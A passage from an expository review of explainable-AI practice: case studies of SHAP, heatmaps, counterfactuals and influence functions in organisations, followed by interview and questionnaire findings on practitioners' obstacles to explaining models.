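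*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method whose percentages have a plainer meaning. Occlusion moves one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and records how the predicted risk changes. If moving the applicant's income to the baseline lowered the risk from 0.70 to 0.45, the figure for income would be 25 percentage points. A SHAP percentage cannot be read this way, because it averages over many combinations of the other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about a model's behaviour, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values mean.

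Customers will probably misread some explanations. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people without machine-learning training studied explanations of a credit-card decision. All nine correctly identified the features that mattered most from a SHAP chart. But four also took the chart as evidence of what would happen if a feature increased, and three used it to work out what the applicant should change. SHAP doesn't provide either kind of information. For example, a low income and a high debt can both count against an applicant, but the chart alone does not show whether raising or lowering either one would help.

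Showing participants other types of explanation alongside the chart did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question and gives them an explanation that does. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly helped people recognise unsupported conclusions. A bank that gives customers percentages may therefore need to tell them what the percentages do not mean.

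### Heatmaps of drivers' faces

Organisation B detects facial expressions in video of people driving. Its engineers used heatmaps, a form of feature attribution for images. The software works backwards through the neural network from an output such as "smile" and highlights the pixels that contributed most to it. For a smile, the engineers expected to see the mouth highlighted.

The heatmaps helped on very small datasets. Engineers could see which scenes led the model to detect a smile where there was none, and could check whether its correct answers depended on the right part of the face. They could not inspect 100 million frames this way. Organisation A can average the Shapley values for income over many borrowers because income means the same thing in every application. A given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a car window in the next, so averaging heatmaps across frames would be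 meaningless. Organisation B considered grouping similar heatmaps by computer, but people would still have had to label each group by hand.

Heatmaps showed Organisation B that its model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth. This was a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but does not reflect what the model is supposed to detect. People often raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model could go wrong when someone raised their cheeks without smiling.

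To limit such problems, Organisation B split its drowsiness detector into parts. Separate neural networks detect signs that experts consider important, such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model combines these signs into a prediction. Engineers can inspect this simple model directly, much as Rudin recommends, though each neural network remains opaque.

### Counterfactuals for Medicare applications

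Organisation C wanted to flag errors in Medicare applications and tell applicants how to correct them. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. As in the earlier loan example, the organisation's software searches for the smallest change to an application x that would change the output of the classifier f. It finds the altered application c that minimises the distance d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

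The software originally used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate applications, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over many rounds. This works with any model and produces several counterfactuals in one run, but it is slow, so Organisation C developed a faster version. Neither version is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. To avoid impossible suggestions, such as becoming younger, Organisation C used the training data to steer the search towards realistic applications and let domain experts rule out certain changes.

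The aim was to help applicants, but the table of cases lists engineers as the audience. The engineers compared models by the average distance between applications and their counterfactuals. A model is fragile if small changes reverse many of its classifications, so the distance is useful to engineers even if applicants never see a counterfactual.

Two of the paper's authors, Shubham Sharma and Joydeep Ghosh, had helped develop the method, so the account of its advantages is partly a developer's description of his own work. It includes no evidence that applicants corrected their errors. Bhatt and colleagues also conclude that counterfactuals are easy for end users to understand. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) casts some doubt on this. In its study of loan decisions, participants who received counterfactuals understood the explanations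 less well than those who received feature-based ones.

Organisations D and E, which moderate content on online platforms, solved nearly the same mathematical problem for a different purpose. Organisation D's engineers searched for the smallest change to an image that would let it evade a filter for violent or adult content. They averaged the size of this change over many test images and preferred models that required larger changes. Organisation E ranked the words in a post by how strongly each affected the model's output, then altered the top words until a sentiment classifier changed its answer. Neither organisation had reason to show the results to the people who had posted the material, because the results would show them how to get past the filter.

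### Influence functions in insurance

Organisation F wanted to show its insurance customers how it had priced similar drivers. It used influence functions to look for the past drivers who had most affected a customer's predicted risk. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for such questions, but only one had deployed them.

Speed was one obstacle. Organisation F found the calculation too slow for a service to customers. The calculation needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix H in the earlier formula, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries.

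The results were a more serious problem, which faster computers would not have solved. The method kept returning outliers, drivers so unusual that they influenced the predictions for everyone. Judging by the formula, this is probably because a past driver whom the model fits badly tends to have a large error gradient, and that gradient enters the score for every customer. A few anomalous drivers can then rank highest for almost everyone, so a customer who asked about similar drivers would have learned about people unlike them. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the method may be better suited to finding outliers.

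### Why explanations stayed inside organisations

Organisations generally considered an explanation correct if it agreed with the judgement of domain experts. Explanations often didn't, partly because the models had learned spurious correlations, so some organisations had an expert check each explanation before users saw it. This check is sensible if an explanation misdescribes the model, but if a bank's model does rely on something absurd, the expert may hold back the explanation that a rejected applicant would need to challenge the decision.

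Many organisations also wanted causal explanations, which one chief scientist called "the holy grail of explainability". The available methods describe how a model's output changes with its inputs, but real outcomes may not change in the same way. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a workshop held after the interviews, where 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed this gap. A model attributes much of a patient's risk to weight, so the patient loses weight. The patient also has high blood pressure, which often accompanies excess weight but is not an input to the model. If the blood pressure stays high, the predicted risk falls more than the real risk.

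Latency, the delay before an explanation appears, was a particular problem for influence functions and remains one for interactive tools. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, note that the amount of computation explanation methods need differs by orders of magnitude, while a system should respond within about one second to avoid interrupting the user's thinking. They recommend computing slow results in advance and storing them. A bank could do this for existing borrowers but not for someone who has just applied, or who wants to know what would happen with a different income.

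Three organisations raised privacy as a concern. Explanations can reveal information about the training data, and influence functions are an obvious risk because they single out individual records. Participants at the workshop thought medical privacy law made any explanation based on training data unlikely in healthcare. Explanations can also expose the model. If a model is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and the explanation is its gradient, a single explanation reveals every weight in w. More complex models take more queries to copy. Bhatt and colleagues mention one countermeasure, training the model under differential privacy, which mathematically limits what anyone can learn about one person in the data. Most organisations may have considered privacy a minor concern only because they were not yet showing explanations to outsiders.

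Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations. Executives considered explainability necessary to meet their company's published AI principles, and one research scientist said that "higher-ups" had strongly promoted it. Sometimes explainability became a "checkbox". A team can then satisfy its managers with a SHAP chart, even if nobody uses it. At the workshop, one participant said that data scientists knew about explanation methods but were "clueless about how to use" them.

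Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals* concludes that the methods themselves must improve before they can serve the public. Organisation F's case supports this, but Organisation A's suggests a different obstacle. Organisation A had already computed the Shapley values and given decision-makers access to them, so latency cannot explain why borrowers did not see them. Doubts about what the values meant and fear of complaints or legal claims may have contributed, but the interviews do not establish the reason.

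### A three-step remedy

Bhatt and colleagues recommend that an organisation settle three things before it chooses a method:

1. Identify who will receive the explanation.
2. Ask these people what they would need to know in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction.
3. Establish what they will do with the explanation. They may only read it, or they may use it to give feedback that changes the model.

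The organisation should then consult the same people again. The bank's applicant might then receive the reason for the refusal, a realistic way to qualify and the name of someone who can review the decision, instead of "44% income, 56% debt".

One workshop participant's organisation had language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris. Its data scientists had no procedure for correcting such errors, so an explanation that exposed one would have been of little use. Another participant said that front-line officials lose trust in a model if they cannot override it in individual cases.

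An organisation that uses only one method to ask people what explanations they need will probably miss much of what they want. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared interviews, focus groups and a survey at a German IT consulting company. The study concerned personnel software rather than a machine-learning model, but the problem is similar. Participants first answered freely and then saw a list of possible types of need. Nine interviews, averaging about 16 minutes, produced 133 distinct needs, 105 of which came up in neither the survey nor the focus groups. The survey of 188 people produced 364, of which 336 were unique to it. Klünder also cites earlier work on a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes to any explanation offered because they see no downside.

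The interviews may also show that people need something other than an explanation method. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), domain experts might ask how a system was designed, while job-seekers might ask about the beliefs behind its use. Feature attributions don't explain those beliefs. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) says that people often think they understand an explanation when they don't, so an organisation also has to test their understanding.

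The three steps appear not to have been tested together. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021), which came out of the Partnership on AI and built on the interviews, describes the closest attempt, a plan for a study. The researchers proposed to consult stakeholders in one industry, choose explanations to suit them, and then have everyone perform the same realistic tasks, half with an explanation and half without. Those who received explanations would also rate their trust in the model before and after. This would show whether explanations chosen in this way help people do their tasks. To tell whether the consultation itself helped, the researchers would also need a group that received a standard explanation, such as a SHAP chart, chosen without consulting anyone. When they published the plan, they had held initial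 conversations with more than 15 partner organisations and had not yet chosen an industry.

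## Interviews in single fields since 2024

In studies published in 2020, Hong, Bhatt and their colleagues interviewed people from many industries. Most later researchers have studied a single field, or even a single company. Comparing their results helps show which obstacles arise wherever people explain models and which come from a particular kind of work.

The least specialised of the newer studies is *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* by Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Nine participants worked for firms that supply AI systems to other businesses, four in the automotive industry and one at a policymaking agency.

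For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024 about software that processes text, for example to match CVs to jobs or detect hate speech. The paper lists ten participants from industry and five academics, but elsewhere gives the numbers as nine and six. The researchers may have counted a data scientist at a start-up research laboratory differently. They had approached 94 people, so those who agreed were probably more interested in explanations than most engineers.

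### What people mean by explainability

When Habiba and colleagues asked participants to define explainability, five spoke of transparency and trust. Six spoke of understanding how a system reaches its decisions, which some valued for debugging. An architect of self-driving systems described a safety requirement that a system should not be biased against people. The definitions varied with participants' jobs and the systems they worked on.

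Such differences can cause trouble before anyone notices them. At the bank in the earlier examples, a compliance officer and an engineer might both ask for an "explainable" credit model. The officer wants reasons to give rejected applicants, while the engineer wants to know why the model does badly on self-employed borrowers. A chart of feature attributions might satisfy the engineer but give the officer nothing to send to applicants.

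The participants in Dhaini and colleagues' study also disagreed about whether explainability and interpretability mean the same thing. Seven of the 15 used the words interchangeably. Ten said that explainability concerns the reasons for a model's output, and ten that interpretability concerns its inner workings. People in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics, so the confusion does not come only from practitioners who haven't read the research.

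Definitions can differ even inside one organisation. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people at the BBC, held between September and December 2023, and a workshop with six participants. Much of the discussion was about the software that recommends programmes on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. Editorial staff wanted recommendations to respect the BBC's values. Data scientists wanted to understand and improve the algorithm, designers thought about labels such as "Why you're seeing this", and lawyers wanted documentation that showed compliance.

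At the workshop, an editorial lead recalled that a BBC recommender had followed a serious documentary about eating disorders with a light-hearted programme about liposuction. The BBC mostly uses collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar habits have watched, so a data scientist might explain the pairing by saying that the two programmes share an audience. Even if accurate, that explanation might not help an editor, who wants to know how to prevent similar pairings.

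Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed thought common definitions would help. Such definitions would probably help newcomers, but they would not settle the differences at the BBC, where staff wanted different things from the same system.

### Methods in use

In Dhaini and colleagues' study, eight participants named SHAP, seven named LIME and six named gradient methods, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input. One participant had found such methods helpful for understanding why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims. The paper also reports that all 15 participants used SHAP or LIME and that some used both. These figures are inconsistent, because eight SHAP users and seven LIME users add up to 15 people only if nobody used both. The researchers may have counted mentions instead of people.

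Eleven of the 15 participants did not consider their methods sufficient for their purposes. The paper doesn't separate industry from academia on this question, and academics who study the weaknesses of explanation methods have some reason to be dissatisfied. But even if every academic was among the 11, so were more than half of the industry participants. Participants most wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand. These aims can conflict, since a short list of important words is easy to understand but leaves out how the words combine.

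Habiba and colleagues found that practitioners used SHAP and LIME mainly to explain models to technical and legal staff, and had no standard method for end users. Their summary lists eight of the 14 participants as having no standard practice. Two of those eight also mentioned Shapley values, so "no standard practice" seems to mean choosing a method for each project rather than having none. One participant built separate dashboards for different audiences, and another added statistics to a decision after an opaque model had made it.

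### The obstacles participants named

Participants in Habiba and colleagues' study most often had trouble with communication:

| Obstacle | Participants (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Communicating with non-technical people | 10 |
| No standard approach | 7 |
| Understanding an opaque model | 6 |
| Balancing explainability with other qualities | 5 |
| Winning trust | 5 |

A few also mentioned limited computing resources, changing data, and compliance with safety rules. One data scientist called the knowledge gap between builders and their audience "the biggest gripe in the industry". This resembles the "curse of knowledge" in Hong and colleagues' interviews. Just before each interview, the researchers showed participants slides on how explainability relates to requirements engineering (the work of establishing what a system must do), and these may have prompted some of the complaints about missing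 standards.

Dhaini and colleagues identified ten challenges, relying mainly on the industry interviews:

| Challenge | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Lack of formalism | Ambiguous terms and no agreed guidelines |
| Differences in understanding | Explanations that are clear to engineers but not to clients |
| Interpreting regulations | Uncertainty about what laws such as the EU AI Act require |
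| Computing and memory | High cost of producing explanations |
| Real-time use | Delays that make a system awkward to use |
| Larger models | Usual methods become infeasible for large language models |
| Performance | Models that are readable by design often predict less well |
| Evaluation | No agreed measures, benchmarks or correct answers |
| Tools | Poorly maintained software libraries |
| Language and domain | Scarce data in languages other than English; engineers who don't know the subject |

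The paper doesn't report how many people raised each challenge, so the list cannot show which matters most. People also complained in 2020 about several of these problems, including slow calculations, unreliable tools and no agreed way to evaluate explanations. The difficulty with larger models and the uncertainty about the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, are newer. The shortage of data in other languages is specific to text and affects explanations indirectly, because a model trained on poor data is harder to explain well.

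Even a good explanation can be useless to an engineer who doesn't know the subject. Participants gave the example of a language-processing engineer trying to interpret an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text. The explanation may highlight exactly the terms the model used, but the engineer can't tell whether a physician would find those terms sensible and may ignore the explanation.

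To make evaluation easier, some participants proposed datasets in which people mark the words that justify each correct answer. Researchers could then score an explanation by how well it matches the marked words. But this would not test whether explanations are faithful to the model, as the same participants said they wanted them to be. For example, a person might mark "five years of accounting" as the reason a CV suits a job, while the model relied on the name of the applicant's university. An explanation that correctly highlighted the university would then score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the accounting experience.

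### The trade-off with accuracy

Seven of the 14 participants in Habiba and colleagues' study said that making a system more explainable often makes it less accurate. One said "we have to scale down to make it explainable", and another said "better explainability leads to poor results". The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed often agreed with this view.

This trade-off arises when a team replaces a complicated model with one that people can read. SHAP and LIME leave the model unchanged, so they add computing time but don't reduce accuracy. Interviews can easily blur this distinction. In Habiba and colleagues' study, six participants spoke of a loss of "performance", a category that includes slower software and higher running costs as well as weaker predictions.

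Neither study measured the loss. Rudin disputes that any loss occurs with tabular data, and Davis and colleagues found only a small one on credit data. The practitioners' belief is more plausible for text, where large language models have no known readable equivalent, but it does not hold for every text task. One participant in Dhaini and colleagues' study, who oversees models at a Canadian financial firm, reported using decision trees to classify text.

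Participants in both studies thought the importance of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability depended on the application. Two of Habiba and colleagues' interviewees would put accuracy first for internet search, but might accept a less accurate model that people can understand for applications that use sensitive private data. Dhaini and colleagues heard that the conflict is worst in medicine and law, which need both. These are also the fields where it is most worth training a readable model and measuring the difference in accuracy, rather than assuming the readable model will be worse.

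### Explanations that help people cheat

Nine of Habiba and colleagues' participants named a trade-off between explainability and the need for security and privacy. Fewer named one between explainability and accuracy. A data scientist discussing software that detects fraudulent car-insurance claims said that explaining in detail why a claim looked fraudulent would show other fraudsters what to avoid. They accepted that customers might still need some explanation, partly for legal reasons. Another participant worried that openness about a system's code, algorithms and training data would make it easier to attack.

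The participants described possible attacks but reported no actual ones. The interviewers also asked specifically about trade-offs, which makes people more likely to think of some. Still, the fraud example shows why an insurer might withhold an explanation that its engineers consider excellent. The insurer could tell an honest customer which document was missing without revealing how the model weighs the rest of the claim.

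### Why news organisations rarely explain recommendations

Kareem and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product owners at nine news organisations, including *Der Spiegel*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the BBC. Seven of the organisations personalised their recommendations. None reported using explanation algorithms such as SHAP for any purpose, though some may have done so. One participant, discussing feature attribution, thought the team's engineers "probably use everything".

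When something looked wrong, engineers mostly checked by hand, inspecting the recommendations for a few users or looking at what a user and similar users had read before. One team converted all its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that colleagues could tell high scores from low ones. Kareem and colleagues consider this kind of checking unsystematic and recommend better tools, but some of the engineers did not see it as a problem. Their difficulties with data and infrastructure, which explanation methods cannot fix, were more pressing.

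Three organisations had internal dashboards. At one, editors could see when an article they had expected to do well had attracted few young readers. At another, engineers showed editors recommendations so that the editors could spot unsuitable pairings. That organisation's recommender had once linked an article about arson attacks at a synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors had objected. The third used its dashboard to show colleagues that the system was not doing what they had asked of it. These dashboards help people judge the results, but they do not necessarily show how the model produced them.

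Participants gave several reasons for not offering explanations to readers. A data scientist whose team discussed the idea about twice a year doubted that readers wanted explanations or that explanations would give the company a business advantage. An engineer at another organisation said that only one person, a student, had asked about its recommender in the first year. Others feared overloading readers, explaining badly or making the system easier to manipulate. One organisation had avoided personalisation and saw less need to explain a system that treated everyone alike.

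The number of enquiries is weak evidence of what readers want, because readers may not know that software chose an article for them or whom to ask about it. The participants' reasons also conflict. One product owner said that newsrooms might fear complaints and preferred not to "poke the bear", but readers who complain after seeing an explanation care how the system works. Kareem and colleagues interviewed no readers, so their study shows what organisations believe about their audience, and this belief is enough to stop a project.

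Some of the people Cools interviewed at the BBC in 2023 held the same belief. A data scientist said that most audiences "just want the content". A colleague who worked on responsible AI disagreed, saying that people would start to question everything the BBC did if it didn't tell them when an algorithm had recommended something. Several respondents thought the BBC put more effort into being open with the public than with its own staff, and some linked this to the licence fee that audiences pay.

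This is the opposite of what Kareem and colleagues found, although their sample also included the BBC. The findings differ partly because Cools studied transparency and explainability together, and so counted notices that an algorithm had chosen a programme. A broadcaster can display such a notice without any explanation method. To reduce information overload, one BBC designer was working on four levels of detail, from basic information to raw data access for specialists. People who only want the programme could ignore everything beyond the first line.

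Respondents at the BBC also disagreed about whose job it was to explain. Some named editorial policy staff, the responsible-AI group or the legal department, and one said it was everyone's responsibility. Another said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". The BBC introduced a governance framework in January 2024, after the interviews. Cools recommends it as a model for other organisations, but the study has no evidence of its effects.

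### Writing explanations into the requirements

A team that wants an explainable system has to make explainability a written requirement, preferably before building the system. Software engineers class it as a non-functional requirement, meaning one that describes how well a system should work, like requirements for speed and security. Teams often leave it until late, and one BBC respondent said that some colleagues first thought about it at the prototype stage. In Dhaini and colleagues' sample, seven participants had treated explainability as a main requirement in their projects, five as an additional feature, and three as neither.

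Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try to write explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance feature covered by EU safety rules. The practitioners said aloud what they were thinking as they worked. The results are preliminary, and the researchers still have to build a framework from them and test it with the same practitioners.

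The participants worked through three steps and tried three established techniques in each:

| Step | Techniques | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what people need | Interviews, brainstorming, task analysis | No shared idea of an explanation; discussion drifted to performance and safety |
| Write the requirements | Structured sentences, use-case diagrams, graphs of conflicting goals | Vague or overlapping requirements that were hard to test |
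| Check the requirements | User feedback, walkthroughs, compliance checks | No measurable criteria; unclear legal terms |

Mistakes in the first step carried over into the others. Participants who had not agreed on a definition of "explanation" wrote vague requirements. When they checked those requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone.

For the bank, a vague requirement of this kind would be "the system shall explain its decisions to loan officers." A testable version might be that nine out of ten loan officers, after one minute with an explanation, can name the two features that most increased the applicant's risk. To write the testable version, the bank has to decide who will read the explanation and what that reader should be able to do. To test it, the bank also has to recruit loan officers, which may be one reason teams prefer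 the vague version.

Only two or three people tried each technique, so the study cannot show which works best. It also did not compare explainability with another quality, such as ease of use. Engineers often write vague requirements for such qualities too, so explainability may be no harder to specify. No legal expert took part in the compliance checks, so the engineers had to interpret legal terms themselves and weigh openness against confidentiality.

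### What clinicians and process engineers want to know

Most of these studies rely on interviews with people who build systems, but two recent ones also include people who would use them. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about how a model worked than about what to do with its output. They wanted to know the model's limitations, which patients it suited, and how much weight to give its output against their own judgement.

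The AI experts tended to offer measures of performance and were unsure how much else to share. One said doctors know that a higher AUC is better, but most probably assume the figure applies to every patient. A model can rank patients well overall and still do badly for one group, such as the very old. A safety expert in Habiba and colleagues' study had suggested giving users understandable figures on performance and robustness, because the algorithm's inner workings would overwhelm them. The Dutch interviews suggest that users would misread some of these figures.

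Some clinicians investigated predictions themselves. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old patient to see how the prediction changed. This simple what-if explanation shows how the model responds to age, but it doesn't establish that the second prediction suits the patient better. The model learned from patients' real ages, and a fit 80-year-old may differ from a typical 70-year-old in ways that the other inputs don't record.

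Most of the clinicians said they could not assess an AI system independently, so they relied on its developers and the bodies that approve such systems. One wanted guidelines like those for drugs, which go through successive phases of trials before doctors use them. An explanation of a single prediction cannot replace such evidence. The clinicians who took part may not be typical, since 18 of the 26 invited declined.

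The evidence from manufacturing is thinner. Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four process engineers for about 15 minutes each at Infineon, the chipmaker where Mević works. The models use sensor data to predict properties such as the thickness of a film on a chip, which could reduce the need for physical measurements. The engineers wanted to know why an error had happened and where to look for its cause. One engineer would first run the AI alongside the existing procedure and compare the results.

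All four engineers called explainability essential, but the interviewers had asked whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions, and few people would say no to that. AI also played little part in the engineers' daily work, so they were describing future needs. Their wish to know where to look for a fault resembles the complaint in Hong and colleagues' interviews that the hard part is often finding which component of a system caused a failure.

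### Which obstacles recur

In every field, what technical staff can easily supply differs from what other people need. Data scientists offer feature attributions to clients, AI experts offer AUC figures to clinicians, and news engineers have to persuade editors who judge recommendations by taste. Unclear expectations are nearly as common. Practitioners at AI suppliers, in text processing, at the BBC and at Daimler Truck all lacked a shared idea of what a good explanation should achieve. Both problems already existed in 2020, and better algorithms alone would not solve either.

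Other obstacles vary by field. Teams that work with text struggle with scarce data in languages other than English. Editorial control matters most in news, where an accurate recommendation can still be offensive. Clinicians worry about acting on a wrong output, since they are legally and professionally responsible for it. Fear of manipulation came up in both car insurance and news, but an insurer stands to lose money directly.

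Most complaints about explanation methods come from people who use them. The news engineers did not report that SHAP was slow or unfaithful, but none of their organisations reported using such methods, so the lack of complaints is not evidence that SHAP would work well for news. If they adopt it, they may have the same problems as the text specialists.

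## Questionnaires: how widespread the obstacles are

Ten of the 14 practitioners Habiba and colleagues interviewed struggled to communicate with non-technical people, but 14 interviews are too few to show how common the problem is elsewhere. Two recent questionnaires deal directly with explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed individuals, most of them academics, and UK regulators surveyed financial firms.

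### Who answered the researchers' questionnaire

Moshkovitz and colleagues received 43 responses and excluded nine from people who had used only interpretable-by-design models, because questions about choosing and checking post-hoc methods did not apply to them. Of the remaining 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia, six in industry, two at research institutes and one at a standards organisation, and one did not say. The paper often calls them practitioners, but some may never have maintained a model that a company depends on.

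Each respondent described a recent project that involved an explanation method. They could tick several listed answers to a question, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The intended audience included machine-learning researchers and practitioners in 21 of the 34 projects, experts in other subjects in 17, and non-experts in 10. Bhatt and colleagues also found that technical staff were the main audience, though "non-experts" could mean either loan officers or loan applicants.

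### What they used, and why they chose it

Twenty respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to enhance trust, 18 wanted to debug or improve a model, and only three (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations.

Using explanations to learn about data is risky because an explanation describes the model. If a bank recorded missed payments more carefully on its older mortgages, a model trained on those records might rate older mortgages as riskier. A feature attribution would correctly show that the age of the mortgage matters to the model, but an analyst would be wrong to treat this as a fact about borrowers.

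Feature attribution was by far the most popular type of method, with 24 users (70.6%). Those users named 16 different techniques, and respondents named 40 across all types. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of this variety is reasonable because tasks differ, but eight respondents had not known which method to choose, and nine had not known how to set a method's parameters. With LIME, for instance, the analyst must decide how close an altered application must be to the real one to count. The analyst cannot tell from LIME's definition what a wider or narrower setting means for the person reading the explanation.

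The same researchers' count of 617 conference papers shows that academics publish on a different mix of methods from the one the respondents used:

| Type of method | Respondents who used it | Papers mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 70.6% | 18% |
| Concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of human concepts | 29.4% | 31% |
| Counterfactual explanations | 26.5% | No figure |
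| Explanations written by a language model | 23.5% | No figure |
| Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations | 11.8% | 19% |
| Data attribution, such as influence functions | 8.8% | 2% to 3% |

One likely reason is that conferences reward novelty, and SHAP and LIME are no longer new. About 77% of the papers had a new method as their main contribution, while only 11% formally defined what the method was supposed to achieve. Practitioners therefore keep getting new techniques but little help in choosing between them.

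The counts of papers are approximate. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The counts are accurate enough to show that most papers propose new methods, but a classifier that gets perhaps one answer in eight wrong cannot reliably measure a topic that makes up 2% of the literature.

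When respondents gave their reasons for choosing a method, convenience came first:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| Interface that suits the end user | 23.5% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that availability and community habits guide the choice of method more than formal guarantees. This agrees with Bhatt and colleagues' remark that SHAP was popular for its convenience. But choosing a popular method may still be sensible for a newcomer, because popular methods tend to be the ones other researchers have examined most. The low figure for the end user's interface is harder to defend, since half the projects were meant for experts outside machine learning.

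### How they checked explanations

Respondents most often checked an explanation by comparing it with what an expert would expect:

| Check | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
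| Did not check, and unsure whether the explanations were correct | 3 |

An explanation can match expectations and still misdescribe the model. This is a weakness of comparing explanations with expert knowledge, and of the preference for intuitive results at Bhatt and colleagues' Organisation A. The five respondents who accepted explanations because they matched expectations took the same risk without consulting anyone.

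A quantitative metric compares the explanation with the model's behaviour, so it does not depend on anyone's expectations. In a perturbation test, the analyst hides a feature and records how much the prediction changes. In the earlier loan example, the predicted risk was 0.70, and SHAP gave debt a larger share than income (0.225 against 0.175). Hiding debt lowers the expected prediction to 0.40, while hiding income lowers it only to 0.45. Debt has the larger effect, so SHAP's ranking passes the test.

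Analysts can also test an explanation by replacing the model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have reflected what the model learned. Another test is to remove the features the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that these tests capture different aspects of faithfulness, so a method can pass one and fail another. None of them can measure whether a loan officer makes better decisions with the explanation.

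They propose testing the metrics too. A bank could first run a study in which loan officers use explanations to look for faulty risk scores, with some explanations rating high on a metric and others low. If officers catch more faults with the high-rated explanations, the bank can use the metric as a cheaper substitute for further studies of that task. Otherwise, it should stop using the metric for that purpose. The first study would still be expensive, and the result would apply only to that task.

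Moshkovitz and colleagues also say that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter in real work. The questionnaire did not cover practitioners' reasons, so respondents may equally have lacked time or not known that the metrics existed.

### The leading difficulties, and how precise the figures are

Two difficulties share first place:

| Difficulty | Respondents | Share |
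|---|---|---|
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Hard to fit the method into existing work or systems | 13 | 38.2% |
| Too little computing power or data | 10 | 29.4% |
| Unclear how to set the method's parameters | 9 | 26.5% |
| Did not know which method to choose | 8 | 23.5% |
| No easy ready-made software | 4 | 11.8% |

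The wording of the second item combines two problems. Respondents would tick it if they could not understand a SHAP chart, or if they understood the chart but could not explain it to a client. The first group needs to learn more about the method, while the second may need a different kind of explanation. The list also had no option for obstacles that came up in the interviews, such as the fear of helping fraudsters.

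Even if the 34 people had been a random sample of everyone who uses explanation methods, the figures would be rough. For a share p among n people, a common formula for the 95% range (the Wilson interval) is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 15 of 34, p is 0.441 and the formula gives 0.447 ± 0.158, or about 29% to 61%. If researchers repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share. The data are therefore consistent with a problem that affects fewer than a third of users or one that affects well over half. They also cannot establish that checking quality is a more common difficulty than fitting a method into existing work, because the two counts differ by only two respondents. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 380 people.

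A larger sample would not correct for bias in who chose to answer. If people who knew how to check explanations were twice as likely to respond as people who did not, each of the 15 respondents who did not know would represent twice as many people as each of the other 19. The true share who did not know would then be 30/49, or 61%. If those who did not know were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be 15/53, or 28%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

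At most, these figures support the conclusion that both leading difficulties are common among people who use explanation methods. The interviews support the same conclusion, and this agreement is better evidence than the percentages alone.

### Most respondents found explanations helpful

Despite these difficulties, 15 of the 34 respondents said the explanation method had helped significantly with their goals, and 11 said it had helped moderately. Five said it had helped slightly, one said it had not helped at all, and two said the question did not apply. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who argue that explanations rarely influence real work, caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

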